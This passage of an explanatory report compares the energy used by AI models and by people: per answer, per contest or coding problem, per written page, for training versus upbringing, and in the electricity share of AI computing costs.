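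The factor of 3.7 is much smaller than the 14-fold gap between Bahi's chat and reasoning answers. Yang and Armour tested the same model on the same problems with and without reasoning mode, and a model may write a long answer to a hard problem even without that mode. Bahi's chat figure is for everyday questions with short answers. The smaller factor is therefore a better estimate of how much energy reasoning adds to a given problem, while the larger one better estimates the increase when someone moves from casual questions to hard ones.

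More thinking can raise scores further, but the energy needed for each extra point varies widely between models. Yang and Armour reran four models with limits above 32,000 tokens. Scores on the 2026 contest rose by 7 to 25 points, and energy use rose by as much as 6.1 times. For the last doubling of the limit, one model used 1 Wh per extra point and another used 239 Wh.

The length of an answer is only a rough guide to how much energy it takes to produce. Two of Google's Gemma models wrote nearly the same number of tokens across the tests, but one used 23 times as much energy as the other. The analysts inferred the agent figures from token counts, which is another reason to treat those figures with caution.

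### Cheaper answers and longer tasks

The energy needed for a task of fixed difficulty has fallen by a factor of ten or more annually in recent years, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Google's 33-fold drop is larger. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to keeping machines busier. Some of the 23 may reflect a switch to smaller models such as Gemini Flash, which Google trains using larger ones as teachers. If a smaller model began serving the median prompt, the median energy per prompt would fall even if no individual model had improved.

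Yang and Armour found no clear relationship between a model's release date and the energy it used per point of test score, which seems to contradict such rapid progress. But they ran all the models on the same few types of hardware with the same software, so their results leave out improvements in either. Newer models also scored higher, which suggests that developers used better methods more to raise scores than to save energy. The most efficient models did improve, using 5 to 32 times less energy per point than the oldest ones in the sample.

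Many models in use are also far less efficient than the best available. Granite-4.2-30b with reasoning on scored 77.6 across the seven tests, while a Gemma 4 model without reasoning scored 79.5 using about a twenty-seventh of the energy. Storing parameters as 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers saved about a quarter of the energy and had almost no effect on scores. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that improvements already in use or close to it could cut the energy per answer by a further factor of 8 to 20.

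People are also giving AI longer jobs. The IEA says that reasoning, video and agent tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer, so a small number of them can use more energy than all the simple answers combined. In Oviedo and colleagues' model, a billion daily queries use 0.7 gigawatt-hours, but 1.7 if one query in ten is long. The expected efficiency gains would reduce the higher figure to 0.8.

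In Bahi's example, one person uses 176 Wh a day on twenty short answers, three reasoning answers, a long document, two images and one agent task. The agent task accounts for 85% of that. By Ostrovsky's figures, an average American household would have to send more than 400 chatbot messages a day to raise its electricity use by 1%. Two agent tasks a day at 150 Wh each would have about the same effect.

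Bahi calculates that if a billion people each requested twenty short answers and ten agent tasks a day, the average power draw would be 63 gigawatts, about as much as that of all the world's data centres in 2026. The short answers alone would draw about 0.3 gigawatts. He offers the calculation as an illustration of scale, not a forecast, and it assumes that agents never become more efficient.

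## Does a person or an AI use less energy for the same task?

A language model on a busy server uses less energy per word than a person speaking. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that a speaker's brain uses 6 joules per word, and the models he examined typically used less. He assumed a speaking rate of 200 words a minute, but most people speak at 100 to 300, so the brain's energy use ranges from 4 to 12 joules per word.

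### Is speech a good measure of thought?

Olin-Ammentorp's figures for the models cover only the GPUs, so it is fair to compare them with the brain alone. A whole data centre should be compared with the speaker's whole body, which uses 30 joules per word. In an example from Oviedo and colleagues, a data centre uses about 1,100 joules for a 300-token answer. That is 7.3 joules per word at Olin-Ammentorp's two tokens per word, or 4.9 at the 0.75 words per token that Couch (2026) assumes in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*. Either way, the data centre uses much less energy per word than the speaker's body.

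The result depends on batching, which is processing several requests at once. When Yang and Armour ran one request at a time on a server with eight H100s, the GPUs used 9.8 to 33 joules per token, depending on the model. That is 13 to 44 joules per word at Couch's ratio of tokens to words, so even a slow speaker's brain would use less.

Speech is also a poor measure of the thinking behind it, though it is a reasonable example of how fast people produce output. Olin-Ammentorp defends using it by noting that people produce around ten bits of information a second in many activities, including solving a Rubik's cube and playing video games.

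Writing takes far longer than speaking. *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI* (Tomlinson, Black and colleagues, 2024) uses Mark Twain's pace of 300 words an hour as typical of authors. At that rate, the brain uses 240 joules per word, 40 times as much as in speech, and the whole body uses 1,200 joules.

Reasoning models similarly raise the AI figure because they generate many tokens before the visible answer. Oviedo and colleagues estimated 3.9 Wh for about 5,000 tokens. If only 300 of those were the visible answer, the data centre would use about 60 joules per visible word, which is 12 times as much as for a direct answer but still a twentieth of what the writer's body uses.

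None of these figures measures the quality of the writing. They also don't account for wordiness, since a model that takes 400 words to make a 100-word point uses four times the energy at the same joules per word. Tasks with a right answer allow a better comparison.

### A contest problem

The AIME mathematics contest gives students three hours for 15 problems, or 12 minutes each. In 12 minutes a person's brain uses 4 Wh and the whole body uses 20 Wh.

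Yang and Armour measured 1.5 to 50 Wh of GPU energy per correct answer among models that got at least 80% of AIME problems right. Those figures include the energy of failed attempts, so the human figures should too. A contestant's brain uses 60 Wh over the three-hour exam, which comes to 5 Wh per correct answer if the contestant solves 12 problems (80%), or 12 Wh if the contestant solves only five.

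| Per correct answer | Brain or GPUs alone | Whole body or data centre |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contestant who solves 12 of 15 | 5 Wh | 25 Wh |
| Contestant who solves 5 of 15 | 12 Wh | 60 Wh |
| Most efficient model | 1.5 Wh | 2.6 Wh |
| Least efficient model | 50 Wh | 86 Wh |

The most efficient model uses about a tenth as much energy as the stronger contestant's body, and the least efficient uses more than three times as much. The choice of model therefore affects the comparison more than whether it counts the energy used by the person's brain or by the whole body.

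Failed attempts can matter even more. Some models in the study hardly ever solved an AIME problem, and the worst used 815 Wh per correct answer. Serving one user at a time would also change the result. On the H100 server, it takes an average of 6.6 times as much energy, which would raise the best model's 1.5 Wh to about 10 Wh, twice what the stronger contestant's brain uses.

The comparison is similar for programming. On LiveCodeBench, a set of coding problems, the median GPU energy per correct solution was 5.9 Wh. A programmer's brain uses that much in about 18 minutes.

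### A programmer's day

In an eight-hour working day, a programmer's brain uses 160 Wh and the whole body uses 800 Wh. Couch, who usually runs two or three coding agents at once for a few hours a day, estimates that they use about 1,300 Wh on his median day. In *The real energy use of agentic AI*, published in The Climate Brink, Zeke Hausfather estimates 3,000 Wh for his average day, with a range of 1,200 to 5,900 Wh. Both inferred their figures from token counts. The figures cover the whole data centre, so it is fairer to compare them with the body's 800 Wh than with the brain's 160 Wh. By that comparison, the agents use 1.6 to 3.8 times as much energy as the programmer.

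But the agents may do more than one programmer's work in a day, and neither Couch nor Hausfather measured how long the same work would have taken a person. A 100-watt body uses 1,300 Wh in 13 hours, so Couch's agents would use less energy than people if they did more than 13 hours' worth of human work a day, which seems plausible for several agents running in parallel. A body uses 3,000 Wh in 30 hours, so Hausfather's agents would have to do the daily work of nearly four full-time workers.

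The two estimates differ mainly because they cover different amounts of work. Couch's median session used about 590,000 tokens and 41 Wh, while Hausfather's used around ten million tokens and 600 Wh. Their energy per token is similar, though both estimates could be wrong in the same direction.

Couch's estimate has one outside check. His 1,300 Wh corresponded to about $17.50 of usage. At that ratio, Anthropic's revenue of about $10 billion a year at the time implies that running its models took 85 megawatts. Josh You of Epoch AI separately estimated more than 80 megawatts. The check is crude, but it makes a tenfold error less likely.

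The blogger Anand made a rough estimate for office work, based on a typical task from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic professional tasks. A person needs about 6.7 hours for such a task, and their brain uses 135 Wh in that time. He estimates that an AI agent uses 50 to 500 Wh, so it might use anywhere from about a third to nearly four times as much energy as the brain. The person's whole body would use about 670 Wh, which is more than his highest estimate for the agent.

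### Failed attempts and human checking

An agent's work usually needs checking, and the checker uses energy too. If a person rejects some of the attempts, the energy for each accepted result is

(energy of one attempt + energy of checking it) ÷ share of attempts accepted

Suppose a programming task would take a person four hours, during which their whole body would use 400 Wh. An agent uses 150 Wh, Bahi's figure for a delegated task, and a person spends half an hour checking the result, which adds 50 Wh. If every attempt is good enough, the total is 200 Wh, half what the person would have used. If only half the attempts are good enough, each usable result takes two attempts on average, or 400 Wh, the same as the person would have used.

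A person can use more energy checking a short AI answer than the AI used to produce it. If a chatbot uses 0.3 Wh to produce an answer and a person spends a minute reading it, the person's whole body uses 1.7 Wh in that minute.

Hausfather's article shows why people need to check an AI's work. The agent he used to analyse his logs counted his tokens twice because the relevant files were stored twice, and he noticed only because the numbers looked too high. People also make mistakes, and programmers routinely review one another's code, so a fair comparison should count only the extra checking that AI work needs.

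### Tasks in the physical world

People and animals probably have their clearest advantage over AI in unpredictable physical environments. Olin-Ammentorp compares AI to a large aircraft, which can carry hundreds of people across an ocean but could never replace a carrier pigeon. He argues that animals cope with limited data and new situations in ways that AI systems still can't.

His argument is about ability, and he gives no energy figures for physical tasks. A low-power computer for robots can draw 15 watts, less than a brain, so power draw alone doesn't show an advantage for biology. A proper test would have a person and a robot do the same job equally well, such as clearing a table in an unfamiliar kitchen. It would count the energy used by the robot's motors and chips and by the person's muscles and brain. Without such measurements, there is no reliable ratio comparable to those for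 mathematics or programming.

### The energy behind a written page

In the most widely quoted comparison of people and AI, Tomlinson and colleagues found that AI systems emit 130 to 1,500 times less greenhouse gas per page of text than human writers do. They report emissions in grams of CO2e, the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming as all the greenhouse gases emitted.

For the AI, they used an informal estimate of 0.38 grams per ChatGPT query. They added 1.84 grams for training, assuming that OpenAI retrained the model every month and that users sent it ten million queries a day. The total is 2.2 grams per query.

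For the human side, they started from everything a person's life emits in a year:

1. The average American accounts for about 15 tonnes of CO2e a year, or 1.7 kilograms an hour.
2. At 300 words an hour, a 250-word page takes about 50 minutes.
3. The page is therefore responsible for about 1,400 grams. For a resident of India, at 1.9 tonnes a year, it is about 180 grams.

Dividing the American's emissions of 1,400 grams by ChatGPT's 2.2 grams gives a ratio of about 640, but Tomlinson and colleagues report 1,100. Their ratio is too high unless an average query produces well over a page of text.

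The AI's advantage shrinks when the user's time is counted. Tomlinson and colleagues calculate that an American who spends a minute writing a prompt and a few seconds waiting accounts for 30 grams, about 15 times as much as the AI. Adding this to the AI's side cuts the ratio from 640 to 43. Ten minutes of revision would add another 285 grams and cut the ratio to about 4. They leave revision out because writers revise with or without AI.

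Stefan Pauliuk, an industrial ecologist, criticised the study in the International Society for Industrial Ecology's *Flawed 'LCA' study on AI gives false impression*. A life-cycle assessment (LCA) adds up a product's environmental effects from raw materials to disposal. Pauliuk mainly objects that a person's yearly footprint includes holiday travel, home heating and public services, which have nothing to do with writing a page. He would accept counting a share of the writer's food and the office space the writer uses.

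Pauliuk also objects to comparing one AI page with one human page, because a user may generate several versions and keep one, whereas a writer's average speed over a long period already includes corrections. The study also leaves out some of the AI's hardware, such as memory, network switches and cooling. He doesn't dispute that AI emits much less per page, but he argues that the method can't show how much less.

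Tomlinson and two of his co-authors defended the approach, without naming Pauliuk, in a later paper with Shaolei Ren, *Reconciling the contrasting narratives on the environmental impact of large language models* (Ren et al., 2024). They argue that an employer in effect rents part of a person's life. A salary pays for much more than the calories someone burns while typing, so they think environmental accounts should also cover everything that supports the worker during working hours.

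The analogy with pay seems to me a weak guide to energy use. An employer covers a worker's living costs through a salary, but the worker would still heat a home without the job.

 They did make the calculation more cautious. On the human side they counted only home electricity, and on the AI side they included the rest of the server and the cooling. They estimated that Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, uses 19.5 Wh to write a 500-word page, which takes a person 1 hour and 40 minutes. The ratio still depends almost entirely on what counts as the writer's energy:

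| Human energy counted | Wh per page | Multiple of the AI's 19.5 Wh |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brain | 33 | 1.7 |
| Home electricity, India | 66 | 3.4 |
| Whole body | 167 | 8.6 |
| Home electricity, US | 850 | 44 |
| All energy use, US | 16,800 | 860 |

The last two rows are both for the same American writing the same page. Ren and colleagues chose the lower one, but home electricity still includes the heating and cooling that Pauliuk wanted to exclude.

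The AI figure is uncertain too. At the rate in Oviedo and colleagues' example, a 500-word page would take about 0.7 Wh, which would make every ratio in the table nearly 30 times higher. Larger models would lower the ratios. Ren and colleagues warn that they could use more energy than human labour, especially in India, where a model needing four times as much energy as Llama-3-70B would already do so.

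Writers often omit these qualifications. Melbourne Business School's *AI agents are scaling fast and so is their energy footprint*, for example, uses the "up to 1500 times" figure to illustrate that generative AI is more efficient than a human.

### Average and marginal energy

All the comparisons so far use average energy, which is the total energy a person or machine uses divided by the work it does. Marginal energy is the extra energy used because a particular task is done in a particular way. The two differ greatly for people, because a person who hands a task to an AI still uses energy to live and eat.

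Concentrating raises the brain's power use by about 1 watt. A student who gives a contest problem to an AI and rests for 12 minutes saves about 0.2 Wh, while even the most efficient model's data centre uses 2.6 Wh to solve it. A programmer who rested all day would save about 8 Wh, while Couch's agents use 1,300 Wh. So handing a task to an AI usually raises total energy use, even when the AI's average energy use is lower than the person's.

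Hausfather describes his AI agents as a net new source of emissions. He estimates that using them takes about 1.1 megawatt-hours of electricity a year, a tenth of what an average American household uses. He estimates that this adds about 370 kilograms of CO2, or 2% of the average American's annual greenhouse gas emissions.

AI can still reduce total energy use if it lets someone switch off equipment. Tomlinson and colleagues assume that a laptop draws 75 watts, so it uses about 62 Wh while someone writes a 250-word page. A chatbot can write the page for less than 1 Wh. The total falls if the writer then switches off the laptop. A writer who starts another page instead keeps the laptop running, so the AI's energy adds to the total, though more gets written.

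What people do with the time they save by using AI can affect total energy use more than the brain or the AI hardware does. *Expert Assessment* describes a "spare time rebound effect", in which time savings lead to more consumption elsewhere.

*Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, treats the energy people use in time freed by AI as an indirect effect of greater efficiency. By Ren and colleagues' figures, the average American accounts for about 10 kilowatt-hours every hour, counting transport, industry and everything else. If a person spends a freed hour on activities that use just 1% more than that, the extra 100 Wh would be enough for more than 300 short chatbot answers. Spending the hour on a walk instead of a drive would reduce energy use.

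The AI's marginal energy can also be lower than its average. Chips process requests in batches, so a chip already serving 100 users needs little extra energy to serve one more, as long as there is spare capacity. If demand keeps growing, operators install more machines, and each request ends up adding roughly the average energy, including a share of what idle equipment uses.

Marginal energy is the right measure for someone deciding whether to use an AI today. Average energy is better for asking whether brains or computers are the more efficient design, because that depends on how much work each does with the energy it needs to run. It is also useful for long-term decisions that change how many people have to be in a place. A company that expands with AI instead of hiring may avoid heating another office and having more staff commute, so the comparison should include that energy but not the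 energy people use at home. On a polar research station or a spacecraft, it should include almost all the energy used to support the crew, since their food, heat and air are supplied there only because of the work.

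## How does training a model compare with raising a person?

In February 2026 Sam Altman answered critics of AI's energy use by saying that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human". He was speaking in New Delhi at an event The Indian Express held alongside the India AI Impact Summit. Anant Goenka, the newspaper group's executive director, had brought up claims that one ChatGPT query uses as much energy as several phone charges, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026). Altman replied that a person needs about 20 years of life and food to get smart, on top of the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived.

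Sam Altman thought it would be fairer to leave out training and compare the energy that a trained model and a person each use to answer a question. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage* that he said AI has "probably" caught up on that measure. He is right about short texts written on a busy server, but some models use more energy than a person to solve a mathematics problem.

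Many critics objected to the comparison itself. Sridhar Vembu, chief scientist at the software company Zoho, said he didn't want to see technology equated with human beings. Wong's Atlantic article *Sam Altman Is Losing His Grip on Humanity* (2026) argued that to "train a human" is to live a life, which is nothing like developing a product. The One Foot Tsunami blog post *More Robotic Than the Robots* (2026) called it "rather the point of our existence".

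The arithmetic still holds despite these objections, but they affect what we can conclude from it. Parents don't raise a child to get questions answered, and the child would eat the same food in a world without AI. A company trains a model only to use it, and would save the electricity if it cancelled the run. Training a model therefore adds to the world's energy use in a way that raising a child doesn't. The comparison is still useful for asking how efficiently brains and machines learn.

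### The energy of growing up

A 20-watt brain uses this much energy in 20 years:

20 W × 20 years × 8,766 hours per year ≈ 3.5 million Wh, or 3.5 megawatt-hours (MWh)

Olin-Ammentorp assumes the whole body uses 100 watts for 25 years, roughly a generation, which comes to about 22 MWh. This total is somewhat too high, because a small child's body uses less than 100 watts.

Neither figure covers learning alone, since the same energy also kept the child alive and moving. Applying Levy and Calvert's 27% share for growing and modifying synapses to the whole brain would reduce 3.5 MWh to about 0.9 MWh, but a child also needs the brain's other activity to learn.

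### The energy of a training run

Epoch AI estimated the energy used to train Grok 4, a large language model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, in three steps:

1. The run took 246 million H100-hours, meaning hours of work by one H100 chip. At 700 watts each, that is 172 gigawatt-hours (GWh).
2. Other computing equipment multiplies this by 2.03, and cooling and power conversion by 1.2, which gives 420 GWh.
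3. Average power during training is about three-quarters of the peak, which brings the total down to roughly 310 GWh.

The number of chip-hours is the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch AI started from what it knew about the previous model, Grok 3, and made assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up, based on often vague company statements.

Many articles, including *Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks* (2025), still quote the 1,287 MWh used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. Training Grok 4 took about 240 times as much energy, and Ostrovsky reports that the power needed to train a leading model has roughly doubled every year.

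| Human energy counted | MWh | Grok 4's training run as a multiple |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brain, 20 years | 3.5 | 90,000 |
| Body, 25 years | 22 | 14,000 |
| All energy use of an average American, 20 years | 1,600 | 190 |

The last row uses Epoch AI's figures for US energy consumption and population. It understates the gap because the consumption figure includes the fuel that power stations burn, while the 310 GWh counts only electricity. xAI got most of that electricity from gas turbines, which lose more than half their fuel's energy as heat. Counting the fuel on both sides would at least double the ratio of 190.

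The energy used to train a small model is much closer to what a person uses. Olin-Ammentorp calculates that 25 years of human life takes as much energy as training a model with 10 billion parameters. That estimate is plausible if the model is trained on a modest amount of text. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a data centre of H100s at 40% utilisation could train such a model on around 300 billion tokens with 22 MWh. Developers now often use trillions of tokens, which would take ten or more times as much energy.

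### Experiments and discarded models

The final training run uses only part of the energy it takes to develop a model. Developers also test designs on a small scale, generate training data, and train models they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs made up 9.6% of spending on computing for research and development at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, the last two being Chinese companies. Total spending on this computing was therefore about 4 to 10 times what the final runs cost.

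Energy use may not follow spending exactly because, as Denain and Wu point out, chips spend more time idle during experiments, and idle chips draw less power. But *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) found a similar pattern when it measured computing instead of spending for Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Experiments, failed runs and other development work accounted for 82.2% of the computing, so the total was 5.6 times the remaining computing. The whole project used about 12.3 GWh, as much as 3,500 brains use in 20 years, even though the models are small by current standards.

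If xAI followed the same pattern as the three companies, developing Grok 4 took between 1,400 and 3,200 GWh, roughly 400,000 to 900,000 times the energy a brain uses while a person grows up.

### Sharing the energy among users and copies

A developer can spread the energy of one training run over many copies of the model. With 90,000 copies in use, Grok 4's training run comes to about 3.5 MWh per copy, the same as a brain uses in its first 20 years. If each conversation in progress counts as a copy, 90,000 isn't many for a company with hundreds of thousands of chips.

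Dividing by users shrinks the figure further. ChatGPT had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026, according to Ostrovsky. The table shows the training energy per user for a model that took as much energy as Grok 4:

| Number of users | Final run only | Including experiments and discarded models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 3.1 MWh | 14 to 32 MWh |
| 1 million | 310 kWh | 1.4 to 3.2 MWh |
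| 1 billion | 310 Wh | 1.4 to 3.2 kWh |

If the training energy is divided among a million users, each user's share is below the brain's 3.5 MWh, even with the highest allowance for experiments. Each user's share of the final training run, divided among a billion users, is less than a brain uses in 16 hours.

This makes AI look better than it should, because a user may get only a few minutes of work a day from the model, while a person's upbringing supports decades of work. Companies also tend to replace their models within a year or two. Dividing by the work done is fairer. If a person works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years, the 3.5 MWh the brain uses while growing up comes to 44 Wh per working hour, about twice the 20 Wh it uses during that hour. If Grok 4 gives a billion short answers a day for a year, its 310 GWh of training energy comes to 0.85 Wh per answer, nearly three times the 0.3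 Wh needed to produce the answer.

By this measure, learning adds a similar proportion for the person and the model, though the match depends on how long each stays in use. Including the experiments would raise the model's share to between 4 and 9 Wh per answer. Ostrovsky's estimate of 0.6 Wh for a chatbot message, which also covers development, would therefore hold only if the model were used much more heavily or took less energy to develop.

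Our World in Data says running models probably takes more energy than training them, and notes that the energy used in Grok 4's training run was only 0.2% of the 155 terawatt-hours that AI data centres used in 2025. That percentage is weak evidence for the claim because it covers only one company's final training run. Including experiments could raise it to as much as 2%, and several other companies develop models of similar size.

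Producing one expert in a rare skill may take many upbringings. A commenter on a LessWrong post by Jesse gave the example of Go, where at least tens of thousands of children enter full-time schools for each one who becomes world champion, and the champion stays on top for only five to ten years. DeepMind's program MuZero reached that level in one training run and doesn't age. At 3.5 MWh each, 10,000 students' brains would use 35 GWh, about a ninth of the energy used in Grok 4's training run. But another commenter replied that Go professionals also cook, file taxes and watch television. Their upbringing taught them those things too, and the students who never became champions also learned much that was useful elsewhere.

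### Does evolution count as training?

Altman mentioned both a childhood and the whole of human evolution. Training Grok 4 took more energy than a childhood does, but far less than human evolution did. If the 100 billion people who have ever lived each used 100 watts for an average of 30 years, together they used about 2.6 × 10^18 Wh, more than eight million times as much as Grok 4's training run.

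In a post, Jesse argues that "training the brain is called evolution". The post compares GPT-3 to a bee because Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, estimated that both perform about 10^12 FLOP/s. Social insects appeared about 150 million years ago, and Jesse estimates that evolving them took 10^38 to 10^44 FLOP. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Jesse concludes that evolution is 15 to 22 orders of magnitude less efficient than training GPT-3, although those figures give a gap of about 14 to 21. The conclusion also assumes that a bee is equivalent to GPT-3, which Jesse admits is open to dispute.

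A more modest argument for counting evolution is that developers usually start a neural network with random parameters, while a newborn's brain already has a great deal of structure. *Rethinking supervised learning* (2020) therefore suggests that training a network from scratch may be more like simulating evolution than like an adult learning a new concept. In experiments described in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025), artificial networks went through simulated evolution before learning by gradient descent. The evolved starting points changed how the networks learned and made them learn faster.

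The size of the genome limits how much of the brain's training evolution could have done. The human genome has about 3.2 billion base pairs, according to *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024). Each pair has four possible values and so takes two bits to record, which means the genome holds at most 6.4 billion bits, or 0.8 gigabytes. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) estimates that listing all the brain's connections could take 10^15 bits, about 150,000 times as many. The genome can encode rules for wiring a brain and for learning, but it is too small to store the strength of every synapse.

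Another commenter on Jesse's post compares the genome to the computer code that defines a network and its learning method. On this view, the trained parameters correspond to what a person learns in life, so a training run should be compared with a childhood. Evolution corresponds to the years of experiments through which developers found designs that work. This analogy fits the genome's size better than Jesse's does.

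Even someone who counts evolution's energy should divide it among the people it produced, just as a model's training energy is divided among its users. Dividing 2.6 × 10^18 Wh among the roughly eight billion people alive today gives about 330 MWh each, a thousandth of the energy used to train Grok 4. Tom's Hardware's *AI energy efficiency comparisons ‘unfair’ bleats Sam Altman* (2026) notes that AI also depends on human evolution. People designed the chips and wrote the text that models learn from. If both sides include all of evolution's energy, that total is so much larger than the energy of a childhood or a training run that the ratio between the two sides is almost exactly one, however efficient the machine is.

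### How much the amount of data matters

If a childhood is the right counterpart to training, the 90,000-fold energy gap exists because Grok 4's training took more operations and its hardware did fewer of them per joule. At Carlsmith's best guess of 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain performs the equivalent of about 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 20 years. If xAI's chips ran at 40% utilization, they performed about 3.5 × 10^26, or 560 times as many. The remaining factor of 160 comes from the hardware's lower efficiency. This split is as uncertain as Carlsmith's guess, but it suggests that more efficient chips would close only part of the gap.

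The extra operations are partly due to models processing far more text than children encounter. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), from a competition to train models on child-sized amounts of language, reports that children encounter fewer than 100 million words by age 13. According to *Baby Scale* (2026), current models often learn from 10^12 to 10^13 words, at least 10,000 times as many. For a model of a given size, training energy rises roughly in proportion to the text it processes.

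The energy gap is much smaller when measured per word. A 20-watt brain uses about 2.3 MWh in 13 years, or at least 80 joules for each word the child encounters. Training Grok 4 used 110 joules per word if xAI trained it on 10^13 words, and 1,100 if it used 10^12. So a model that could learn as much from each word as a child does might need little more energy than a child's brain.

This comparison is rough because words are only part of what people and models learn from. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) treats such word counts as illustrative, because people also learn by seeing, moving and interacting with others. Models now learn by practising on problems as well as by reading. Morrison and colleagues found that the training after the initial reading took 17 times as much energy for Olmo 3's reasoning models as for its ordinary chat models, mainly because the reasoning models had to generate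 many practice answers.

Children also seem to get better at learning as they go. In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026), children's word learning sped up as they encountered more language, but language models' didn't, even when the models learned from speech addressed to children. So training models on the kind of language children hear doesn't seem to be enough to make them learn as efficiently as children.

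Because it trains on far more text than a person reads, a large model can answer questions in many more professions and languages than any one person can. Matching that breadth would take many specialists, but the brains of a thousand of them would together have used only 3.5 GWh by the age of 20, about one ninetieth of the energy used in Grok 4's training run.

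## How much of the cost of AI computing is electricity?

Electricity usually makes up 5% to 10% of the cost of AI computing, and hardware makes up most of the rest. Epoch AI estimates that industrial electricity costs an average of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour in the states where US data centres cluster. At that price, the 310 gigawatt-hours used to train Grok 4 would cost about $26 million. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) uses a rental price of $2.40 an hour for each H100 chip. At that price, the run's 246 million H100-hours would cost about $590 million. xAI generated most of the power itself, so its electricity cost was probably different, but it would have to be many times higher to come close to the cost of the chips.

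### One accelerator for a year

Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) puts its price at about $3 million, or $4.5 million with the land, building, electrical systems and cooling it needs. That is about $41,700 per chip for the rack and about $21,000 per chip for the rest.

Getting a yearly cost means spreading these prices over the time the equipment stays in use. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) assumes four years for computing equipment and 15 for the building, power and cooling systems.

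They also report that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was running about 100,000 of these chips in December 2025, with a capacity of just over 200 megawatts. That is about 2 kilowatts per chip at full load. Epoch AI assumes that data centres average 71% of full load, which gives 1.4 kilowatts. The electricity for one chip then costs

1.4 kW × 8,766 hours × $0.0834 per kWh ≈ $1,020 a year

or about $860 at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour.

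| Cost of one Blackwell chip | Purchase price | Useful life | Cost per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the server rack | $41,700 | 4 years | $10,400 |
| Electrical systems | $7,400 | 15 years | $490 |
| Land, building, cooling and other | $13,600 | 15 years | $910 |
| Maintenance, network and other running costs | | | $1,180 |
| Electricity | | | $1,020 |
| Total | | | $14,000 |

Electricity is about 7% of the total cost of AI computing. Including interest on the money spent on the equipment would make the share slightly smaller.

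Electricity is a much larger share of running costs alone. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* estimates that running a rack for a year costs $190,000, of which $105,000, or 55%, is electricity. Newkirk and colleagues similarly call electricity a data centre's primary operating cost. Its share of the total cost can still be only 7%, because running costs are small compared with the price of the rack.

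### What changes the share

The next table changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Electricity per year | Total per year | Electricity's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As above | $1,020 | $14,000 | 7% |
| Electricity costs 4 cents per kWh | $490 | $13,500 | 4% |
| Electricity costs 15 cents per kWh | $1,840 | $14,800 | 12% |
| The rack lasts 3 years | $1,020 | $17,500 | 6% |
| The rack lasts 7 years | $1,020 | $9,600 | 11% |
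| Average load is 50% | $730 | $13,700 | 5% |
| Average load is 100% | $1,460 | $14,400 | 10% |

Electricity makes up about a quarter of the total cost only if several of these changes happen together, for example if a rack runs at full load for seven years on electricity priced at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Operators can cut the cost of computing much more by keeping their chips busy than by finding cheap power. A busier chip uses more electricity, but it also does more work for the same purchase price, so each unit of computing costs less. If the work rises in proportion to the load, going from 50% to 100% load cuts the cost of a given amount of computing by 47%. Halving the price of electricity cuts it by less than 4%.

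*Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) makes a similar calculation for a GPU in China that costs 120,000 yuan and lasts three years. At full use it costs $0.78 an hour, of which $0.08 is electricity. The paper divides this total by the share of time the GPU is busy, so at 70% each useful hour costs $1.11. This slightly overstates the cost of idle time, because an idle chip draws less power than a busy one.

### Published estimates

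*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) calculated the cost of training AI models up to 2023 by adding the cost of energy to the value the hardware lost during each training run. On average, the accelerators accounted for 44% of the total, the rest of the servers for 29% and the network between them for 17%, leaving about 10% for energy.

The same study found that energy made up a smaller share, 2% to 6%, of the whole cost of developing four models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. The share is smaller because the whole cost includes experiments and the pay of research staff. Staff pay alone accounted for 29% to 49%.

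Epoch AI's newer estimate is for a data centre with 1 gigawatt of computing equipment, all of it GB200 racks. The data centre costs about $8.5 billion a year, including the cost of capital. With 14% added for cooling and other overhead, its electricity costs

1 GW × 71% × 1.14 × 8,766 hours × $0.0834 per kWh ≈ $590 million

or 7% of the total. Epoch AI also calculates what happens if the computing equipment lasts for a shorter or longer time. The total rises to $13 billion a year with a three-year life and falls to $7 billion with a seven-year life, so electricity's share ranges from about 4.5% to 8.5%.

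The investment firm Bernstein estimates a higher electricity bill of $1.3 billion a year for a gigawatt site, as reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. The estimate is higher because it assumes a price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour and, apparently, constant full load. Combined with Epoch AI's other costs, this bill would make electricity about 14% of the total.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare electricity spending with revenue instead of cost, and find that it equals less than 5% of revenue at 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. This is lower than its share of cost partly because revenue includes profit. In their model, doubling the price of electricity lowers the lifetime value of a 100-megawatt US data centre, worth about $10 billion, by $441 million. A one-year delay in opening would cost more.

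| Estimate | Electricity's share | Share of what |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cottier and colleagues, average | about 10% | Hardware and energy for training |
| Cottier and colleagues, four models | 2–6% | Hardware, energy and staff for development |
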